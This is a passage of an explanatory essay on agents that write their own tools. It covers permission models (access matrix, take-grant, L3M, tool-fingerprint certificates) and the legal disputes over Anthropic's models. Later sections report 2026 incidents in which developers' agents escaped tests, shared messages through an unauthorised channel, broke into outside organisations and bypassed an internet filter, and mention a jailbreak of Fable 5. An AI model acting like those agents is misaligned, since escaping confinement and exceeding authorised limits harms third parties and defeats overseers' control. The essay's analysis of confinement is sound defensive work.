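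Nobody has to review the sequences one by one, though, because most are harmless or pointless. Suppose that one of the ten tools reads patient records and another sends email, and the owner worries only about sequences in which the agent reads a record and sends an email later. In 9^5 = 59,049 sequences, the agent never reads a record. In another 5 × 9^4 = 32,805, it reads one but sends no email afterwards. That leaves

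100,000 − 59,049 − 32,805 = 8,146

sequences to worry about, and a single rule that blocks email after the agent has read a record stops all of them. But the rule has to recognise what each tool does. A self-made tool that reads a record and sends it in the same call would look like one harmless step unless the rule also applied to the actions inside the program.

A new program also normally runs with all the permissions of the account that starts it. The clinic's program for finding adjacent appointments needs only the calendar, but if the assistant's account can open patient records, so can the program. Xiong and Zhang similarly note that the text of a skill can have different powers on different computers. The owner therefore can't rely on a list of tool names and needs to consider the agent's authority, meaning everything it can bring about with its permissions, including through other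 programs.

Finally, Lin and colleagues warn that saved tools can carry passwords and personal data from one task to another. For example, the assistant might leave the mother's phone number in the program it wrote for her and use the same program for another family a week later.

A saved tool can also be used after the developer withdraws its consent. If Anthropic closed the clinic's account, the program would still be on the clinic's computer. The clinic could set a timer to run it every Friday without any model, or give the program's description to another company's model, which could then use it.

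### The capability ratchet

Lin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this persistence. They argue that agents which improve themselves almost never give up a capability once they have gained it, and call this a "capability ratchet", after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. A dangerous tool that proves useful would stay in the library, pass to later versions of the agent and combine with other tools. If T_t is the set of tools after t rounds of improvement, a strict ratchet would require

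T_t ⊆ T_{t+1}

in every round, meaning that the agent never loses a tool.

Their experiment supports part of this. They gave Hermes 40 harmful inputs, three times each, and all 40 left lasting changes when sent through the route Hermes uses to write its own skills. Neither Hermes nor OpenClaw offered a way to revoke such changes or return to an earlier version. The researchers also cite a study in which agents using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with security weaknesses in over 76% of cases.

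These results show that bad changes can persist. Nobody followed an agent for months and counted its tools, so the results don't show that a library only grows. Some of the figures also need care, because the survey reports that Hermes's scanner blocked only 1 of the 40 inputs on the route where it ran, but its conclusion says the scanner blocked 5 of 8.

A saved tool is normally a file, and an owner who knows about it can delete it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to an agent's prompts, memory and tools as "more easily reversible" than changes to its model's weights. Deletion may not undo what the tool did, and the owner has to find every copy, but this is still much easier to reverse than the word "ratchet" suggests.

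Lin and colleagues themselves describe tools disappearing. A tool that checks permissions or validates inputs slows the agent, so a system that keeps whatever improves its scores may discard it. The agent would then lose a capability and become more dangerous. This contradicts strict growth but supports the narrower claim that an agent judged only on finished tasks has little reason to discard a dangerous tool that helps it finish them. Its designers can change this by including safety in the score.

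ClawHub provides an indirect test, because it is a library that many people add to and remove things from. Of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang found on 22 June, 63,574 were still there on 14 July. The other 1,601, or about 2.5%, had gone within 22 days. If skills kept disappearing at that rate, the share of the June skills left after a year would be

0.9754^(365/22) ≈ 66%.

About 4,500 other skills appeared over the same 22 days, so the registry grew despite losing old entries. The pattern may differ for a single agent's library. A skill that disappears from ClawHub can also remain on the computers of people who installed it.

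Large libraries also become hard to use. If each description took a modest 50 tokens, describing all 65,175 skills would add about 3.3 million tokens to every prompt. Xu and colleagues note that harnesses with many tools therefore search for the relevant ones and show the model only those. The agent can't use a tool that the search misses. Lin and colleagues describe how uncontrolled skill-writing could slow Hermes until it stopped responding, because it loads every skill when it starts.

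A person or a program therefore has to prune the library. This problem is older than language models. Ren and colleagues recall EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user weeding out the unproductive rules.

Account permissions and network rules, which sit outside the tool library, set the firmest limits on what the assistant can gain by writing tools. If its account can't open the clinic's payroll folder, a program it writes can't open it either. If the network blocks every outside address, no email tool it writes can send a message to one. To get past these limits, the assistant would have to find a flaw in the software that enforces them, or get a password or permission from somewhere else. Tools it writes let it do more with the access it has but don't give it more access by themselves, so some designs for limiting such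 tools concentrate on permissions.

In practice, the owner may expand the agent's access instead. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable running such an agent without isolating it, for example in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with strict firewall rules. He thought many people simply installed OpenClaw on their laptops. Someone who starts by connecting a calendar may add email a week later and a bank account the month after, because each connection saves time. They lose nothing by deleting a forgotten tool, but if they disconnect the email account, they have to answer messages by hand again.

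## Limiting what a self-made tool can do

An owner who relies on permissions to limit an agent needs to know whether the agent can gain access it wasn't given. The clinic's assistant may be unable to open patient records today but able to next week, through a program it has written or an account it has opened. Computer scientists were studying this problem for people and ordinary programs fifty years ago.

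### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions with a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, which is a person or running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one program can have rights over another. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object, such as read or write to it.

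A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a short series of operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. Many leaks are harmless, since any useful system lets people share some files. The clinic worries that the assistant will gain one particular right, the right to read patient records.

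Suppose the main account on the clinic's server can read both the calendar and the records, and the assistant can read only the calendar.

| | Calendar | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | read | read |
| Assistant | read | none |

The assistant and any program it starts can use two commands. "Start" creates a program with all the main account's rights. "Collect" gives a program's maker any right the program has, since the maker sees the program's output. The assistant can therefore gain the right to read the records by starting a program, which has that right, and then collecting it.

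| | Calendar | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | read | read |
| Assistant | read | read |
| New program | read | read |

The clinic meant to give the assistant narrow access but ran the assistant's programs under a powerful account. A modified "start" would give a new program only rights its maker has.

| | Calendar | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | read | read |
| Assistant | read | none |
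| New program | read | none |

The assistant can't gain the right to read the records by collecting from this program, however many commands it runs. At the start, no member of the assistant's "family" (the assistant, its programs, their programs and so on) has that right. Starting another program doesn't change this, because its maker doesn't have the right to pass on. Collecting doesn't change it either, because no program in the family has the right.

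This proof leaves out the clinic's manager, who could give the assistant access. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted people from the matrix before testing it, because otherwise nearly every system would count as unsafe.

### Why there is no general test

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can determine, for every matrix and set of commands, whether a right could leak.

They did this by making a matrix imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square, and an extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each step the machine can take has a command that makes the matching change to the matrix, creating a new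 subject when the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether that will happen. A general test for leaks would be such an algorithm, so it is impossible.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but this result still holds. They also questioned the paper's definition of a leak, which includes restoring a right that a subject had at the start and then lost. An owner more often wants to know whether a subject can get a right it didn't have at the start. Tripunitara and Li showed that no general algorithm can answer that question either.

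Some restricted systems are easier. If the commands can't create anything, the matrix has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all. That may still be hopeless in practice. A matrix with 10 rows, 20 columns and 3 kinds of right has 600 entries that can each be present or absent, and therefore

2^600 ≈ 4 × 10^180

possible states. An agent that writes tools also creates new subjects all the time, so this case doesn't describe it. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but starting a program takes at least two, since it creates the program and gives it rights.

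The take-grant model is more useful. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. In the model, arrows represent permissions. A subject with the "take" right over another can take any right the other has, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give the other any right it has itself. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and give up rights.

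Because these rules are fixed, the analysis is fast. If all the subjects cooperate, the assistant can get a right whenever a chain of take and grant arrows between subjects, pointing in either direction, connects the assistant to a subject that has the right. The clinic's first design has such a chain, because the main account can grant rights to the new program and the assistant can take them from the program. The fixed rules also let a subject that can grant pass on every right it has, so the clinic can't write a rule that lets the main account share the calendar but never the records.

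### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar proof to argue for a much larger claim. It assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could run any program a computer can run. Containing such an AI would require a procedure that decides in advance whether running a given program would harm people.

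The keepers can't have a procedure that correctly decides whether any given program is dangerous. If they had one, they could use it to find out whether any program ever finishes. They would write a new program that runs a harmless simulation of the original and then does something harmful if the simulation finishes. The procedure would call the new program dangerous exactly when the original finishes, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A general test for leaks is impossible for the same reason.

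The proof is correct, but it assumes that the keepers must judge every program correctly. Real keepers could avoid that impossible task by refusing any program they can't prove safe, though they would turn away some harmless and useful programs. Harrison and colleagues had made the same point about their own result. They noted that no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for a particular programming language and prove that it is unambiguous. They wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification".

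The clinic's second design is a small example of a design that has been proved safe, although no algorithm can decide the safety of every design. But the proof covers only the right to read patient records. An assistant that can't read them may still harm patients by cancelling their appointments, or find a flaw in the server that the matrix doesn't describe. It may also persuade the manager to give it access, as Yudkowsky did with his gatekeepers. The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is therefore fairly strong for an ordinary agent with a narrow job but weak for a superintelligence, which would be better at finding whatever the proof left out.

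### L3M

L3M is an open-source harness that applies the clinic's second rule to tools an agent writes for itself. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) summarise its aim in *L3M*, an Amazon report, as "Capability grows; authority does not." They wrote the harness in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

A person first writes a grant, which might allow the agent to change files in one folder and fetch pages from two websites. When the agent starts, L3M makes a token for each permission in the grant. Every built-in operation on files or the network requires the matching token, and the rest of the program can't make one. If the grant doesn't include the network, the model never sees the tools that use it.

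Suppose the clinic's assistant runs in L3M, with the calendar stored in its folder, and writes its program for finding adjacent appointments. The assistant can save the file without approval because L3M can undo the edit. The next time the assistant starts, L3M runs three checks before offering the program as a tool.

1. It checks the form of the program's text before processing it, because merely processing Lean code can cause some of it to run. It also rejects programs that use unsafe features, try to make their own tokens or rely on unproved assumptions.

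2. It compares the program with its own declaration of the access it needs. A program that declares only file reading but contains a web request fails this check.

3. It compares the declaration with the kinds of access that self-made programs may have, and with the agent's tokens. If the agent has no token for the network, it can't use a program that declares network access.

A running program gets the agent's tokens, and L3M checks each operation again, for example to make sure a file is really in the permitted folder. The program can't open a shell or call the model. It can start helper agents, but L3M rejects any request to give a helper more than the agent's own grant allows.

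Lean has verified proofs of several of these rules. One shows that a new helper's grant never exceeds its parent's, another that no agent can issue a grant to itself, and a third that an accepted program directly uses only approved building blocks. Each proof covers a single check. Eisenach and colleagues argue from the design and from tests that the checks together confine a malicious program, but they haven't proved it. They say there is no proof that such a program is harmless while L3M is loading it. The proofs also depend on Lean, the Linux operating system and several other programs working correctly.

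Their experiment measured how much work agents could do under these limits, but included no attempts to break out. They chose 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each. The restricted version of L3M gave the agent no shell and allowed only actions that L3M could undo or whose scope a token had limited in advance.

| Harness | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
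|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M restricted, with self-made programs | 27.0% |
| L3M restricted, without self-made programs | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the restricted version achieves about two thirds of what L3M achieves with a shell. The gap is wider when measured by successful attempts, of which there were 18 without a shell and 34 with one. The apparent benefit of self-made programs comes from one task out of 37, so the experiment doesn't show that they help. L3M was new and nobody had tuned it yet, which probably explains part of the gap between it and Claude Code.

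A model without a shell does much worse on tasks designed for a command line. That would probably matter much less to a clinic that only wants to manage appointments, but a software company might reasonably refuse to give up the shell.

L3M is also designed to ask people for approval less often. Its report cites a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many people click through them. In L3M, a second model reviews risky actions and discusses them with the agent, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. When the researchers tested this review on shell commands, 2.4% of the reviewed calls reached the stage where a person decides. Review added roughly 85% more model calls per attempt and had no clear effect on the success rate.

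### Credentials tied to a list of tools

L3M protects only those who run their agents in it. Another approach checks agents when they try to use a service, such as a bank or a database of patient records. These services recognise an agent by its credentials (passwords, keys or certificates). In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) points out that ordinary credentials stay valid when the agent changes. A company might approve an agent for writing and testing code, and the agent could then add a web browser and keep using the same credentials.

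Zhou proposes certificates that stop working when the tools change.

1. A person or organisation approves a list of the agent's tools, with each tool's version, permissions and a fingerprint of its code. A fingerprint (technically a cryptographic hash) is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes it.

2. The approver signs a certificate that names the model and contains a fingerprint of the whole list.

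3. When the agent wants to use a credential, a verifier computes the fingerprint of the current list and compares it with the certificate.

4. If they match, and the certificate passes the other checks, the agent gets access. If they differ, it must wait until somebody approves the new list.

A message from a patient doesn't affect the fingerprint, so the clinic's assistant could talk to hundreds of patients under the same certificate. If it gained a tool for ordering prescriptions, it would lose access to every service that required the certificate, including the calendar.

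Zhou tested the system on a group of five agents that used Claude. It detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, with 630 tool calls in total. It added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute. Zhou designed both the defence and the attacks, and several of the attacks were exactly the changes that the fingerprint is meant to reveal. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works as intended, but not how well it would work against an inventive attacker.

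*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends fresh approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's input format changes. A prototype in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) issues a separate signed credential for each tool, tied to the tool's description and the version of the tool list. It rejects a call whose credential has expired or doesn't match.

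The shell is the largest gap in Zhou's proposal, because its entry on the list stays the same no matter how many programs the agent writes with it. Zhou acknowledges that the certificate can record that an agent may run code but can't be used to predict what code it will run. He suggests either confining that code or monitoring it as it runs.

A harness could add every saved program to the list, but then each new program would require approval. Live-SWE-agent, the programming agent in the previous section, wrote about three tools per problem. A test of 500 problems would therefore require about 1,500 approvals, or 50 hours of work at two minutes each. People who already approve 93% of prompts would probably not read many of those programs. Zhou estimates about 520 renewals a year for ten tools with weekly updates and calls the overhead negligible, but that includes only the computer's time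 for signing, not the time a person needs to judge each change.

The agent's authority can also grow while the list stays the same. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes the general case, in which an approved tool creates a new account or credential. For example, the clinic's assistant might use its browser to register with a dental supplier, and could then order on credit. The paper proposes checking what the new account would allow in combination with what the agent already has. Credentials can also outlast the permission behind them, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found almost no work on retiring them when that happens.

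A simpler precaution is to keep passwords away from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway, a separate program that checks each tool call and adds the password only after approving it. A self-made program that bypasses the gateway therefore has no password to use. The gateway controls only the tools routed through it, so the design can also put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Many current harnesses do not take this precaution. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three agent programs and found that every tool process they started inherited their credentials, much as every program in the clinic's first design inherited the main account's rights.

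### What these designs do not prevent

An agent can do a lot of damage with permissions that its owner meant to give it. The clinic's assistant needs permission to move appointments, and the same permission lets it move every patient to the wrong day. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her email using access she had chosen to give it. L3M could restore the clinic's calendar file, but it couldn't recall the confirmations the assistant had already sent. Zhou's certificate would remain valid throughout, because the tools hadn't changed.

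Eisenach and colleagues describe a way to reduce the danger from instructions hidden in a stranger's text. Suppose the assistant must find out whether an email asks for a cancellation. A small program gives the email to a helper agent that has no access to files or the network, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer. The main assistant never reads the email. Whatever instructions the email contains, each answer can carry at most

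log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

of information to the assistant, assuming that the helper can't signal in some other way, for example by answering slowly. The email can still cause a wrong answer and cost a patient an appointment, but it can't tell the assistant to copy the patient records. This protection works only if the clinic sets it up and the assistant doesn't also read its email directly.

Mistakes in the grant are harder to guard against. If the clinic's manager allows the assistant to read a whole disk when it needs only one folder, L3M will enforce the wrong limit. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their harness enforces the person's choice but doesn't ensure that the choice is a good one. The grant may also have been right when the manager wrote it and become wrong when somebody later saved the payroll in the same folder.

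Finally, the operator can use a different harness. L3M is free, but so are harnesses that give the agent a shell and every password on the computer. A model's developer could require L3M in its contracts, but it would struggle to tell from API traffic whether a customer had removed the checks. A bank has more power because it can refuse any agent without a valid certificate. But unless the bank could independently inspect the operator's computer, it would have to trust that computer to report the real list of tools.

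### Escapes from developers' own tests

Agents got out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

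METR published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Such a channel can invalidate a proof about an access matrix. If the matrix shows that two agents can't communicate when they can, each may benefit from rights that only the other was supposed to have.

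Anthropic's failures went unreported for longer. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest test dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured tests and reports that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

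OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns. The delay shows caution but is not evidence that Meta's agents had escaped.

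OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, 23 days after its large training run began. An agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

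On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The problem was with the model's behaviour as well as its surroundings.

### Would outside operators do better?

If OpenAI and Anthropic struggle to confine their agents, an operator such as a dental clinic will probably struggle more. The developers have security staff, large budgets and more experience with their models than anyone else. Most outside operators have none of these, and they often start from worse defaults. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted text, independent action, extensions and privileged access, and their extensions inherit the privileges of the whole program.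 The paper analyses the design and does not measure how often such agents fail, but the harmful skills on ClawHub and the people who installed OpenClaw directly on their laptops support its argument.

However, the developers had a harder job than the clinic does. They were running very capable models, sometimes hundreds at once, on tasks that called for breaking into computers. The clinic's assistant has no such tasks, and it can work without a shell or general internet access, on a network that reaches only the calendar and the email service. A clinic that sets this up properly may well confine its agent better than OpenAI confined its own in July.

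The incidents also don't reveal how often confinement fails, because the companies' disclosures count the failures without the number of successful runs. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape. It should expect 10 escapes. A small business that is ten times worse at confinement, but runs only 1,000 sessions, has a probability of

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

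of at least one escape in a year. Most such businesses will have no trouble and may think their precautions are adequate. But 10,000 of them would together have about 1,000 escapes, a hundred times as many as the developer. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much harm each agent could do once it got out.

The conclusion about outside operators is therefore sound for those who do what the developers did, such as a security firm that gives a strong model a shell, attack tools and an internet connection, but much weaker for operators with narrow jobs and strict permissions. Many operators are somewhere in between, like a programmer whose harness gives the agent a shell and the company's passwords by default.

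Such operators are probably at the greatest disadvantage in noticing a failure. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents, yet it took nine days to connect the agents with an attack that the victim had already announced. A programmer who keeps no logs might not find out until the victim calls. If the model is hosted, its developer might notice first, but if it is an open-weight model running on the programmer's own computer, the victim might be the only one able to notice.

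## Governments that order access closed or opened, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves when to pause work after those escapes, but twice in 2026 the US government tried to decide for Anthropic who could use its models and for what. In February it demanded that Anthropic permit two military uses of Claude that the company had forbidden, and in June it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models.

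### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national-security customers that run on Anthropic's partners' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

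In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

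The Pentagon answered that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its competitors had never raised such concerns. The Justice Department later argued that the restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation, as Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

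Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it was well placed to judge whether the model was reliable. Its argument about surveillance partly concerned what the law should allow, which elected officials can reasonably say is for them to decide. But the Pentagon was free to buy from a company with fewer objections.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors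 from doing any business with Anthropic.

### A weapon as an output method

A military that connects Claude to a weapon supplies the harness, the program that turns the model's replies into actions, as the dental clinic does with its calendar. Whether the weapon is autonomous depends largely on the harness. If it requires an officer to confirm each target, a person still makes the decision. The military could remove that step without changing the model, just as the user who ran ChaosGPT switched off Auto-GPT's approval step.

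Anthropic had less control over the Pentagon than over the clinic, whose prompts and tool descriptions pass through Anthropic's API. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

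Training Claude to refuse could have helped, but whether it refuses depends on what the prompt reveals. A request to find the vehicles in an aerial photograph might come from a traffic survey, a training exercise or a drone. Even if the Pentagon had agreed to both limits, Anthropic would have had to rely on officials to obey the contract and on someone to report any breach. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, so the dispute was over permission for future uses.

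### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California it won a temporary block on 26 March and most of its claims on 27 August. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and the court found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so. The government had originally relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, but by August nobody disputed that Anthropic could not.

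The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, rejecting Anthropic's challenge.

The second law covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or hostile, like the sabotage mentioned beside it in the statute. She warned that the government could otherwise designate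 any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. Refusals and the power to cut off access are two of the ways a developer keeps control, but they also put the supply at risk for a customer that depends on the model in wartime.

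Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are weak evidence without a count of the similar requests the court denied.

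For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The September ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model the company had first released only to selected organisations.

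### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

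Lutnick's letter cited export laws but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company later learned about the trigger. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the warning about the jailbreak reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

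Some of this is disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who saw the work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. One unnamed source gave suspected Chinese access to Mythos as a further reason for the order, but Anthropic told reporters that the government had never raised the issue.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It called the finding behind the directive too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In Anthropic's later tests, which supported this view, eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, could write the same demonstration as Fable 5. Independent confirmation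 would be useful, since Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted access to its products restored.

Anthropic also warned that the same standard would stop almost all new releases, because no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This objection is good if the government meant to recall a model over any successful bypass, but weaker if officials feared that this bypass would lead to worse ones. Officials didn't publish their reasoning.

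The legal basis was also new. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators doubted it already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

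Access returned in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick permits Mythos 5 for listed organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

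About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in the first stage, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Many other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, had to wait. Lutnick reportedly lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks proactively. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

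### Why it was easier to cut off everyone

Anthropic cut off its customers' access to Fable 5 within hours and kept it off for about 19 days. Customers kept their harnesses and any tools that Fable 5 had written, and could use them with Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Z.ai could not have cut off access to GLM-5.3 in this way once people had downloaded the weights.

Anthropic said it disabled the models for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The difficulty extends beyond logins because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, people also reach a model through API calls, tools inside their employer's software, and autonomous agents.

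Suppose the dental clinic had been using Fable 5, with a Canadian receptionist and patients from a dozen countries. Anthropic would know which account sent a message, but not who typed it. It would have to make the clinic check everyone's nationality or cut the clinic off. It is also unclear who would count as having access. A patient who receives a confirmation has seen the model's output, but may not know that a model wrote it. Hoefer asks whether the export in such a case is the weights, the running of the model or the capability itself.

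A fairly accurate nationality check would still have left Anthropic in breach. As a hypothetical example, if a service had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and its check was wrong about 1% of people, it would admit 500,000 foreign nationals without a licence and shut out 500,000 Americans. A company facing criminal penalties would have reason to prefer switching the model off. Lutnick's list of approved organisations avoided much of the problem because it exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had a reason to check nationality inside them.

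The Pentagon had a similar problem as a customer. It allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, where Claude could be part of many other programs. It chose to remove Claude completely rather than review each use, and the D.C. court accepted that case-by-case review would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty.

### Who answers in law for an added tool

Neither dispute settled what the law requires of someone who connects a tool. The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the other parts that make it usable. A company that builds a system and sells it or starts using it under its own name is the provider of that system. If the dental clinic were in the EU, it would therefore be the provider of its assistant, even though it had never trained a model.

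Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Connecting a calendar involves no training, so a company that only does this would not become the model's provider.

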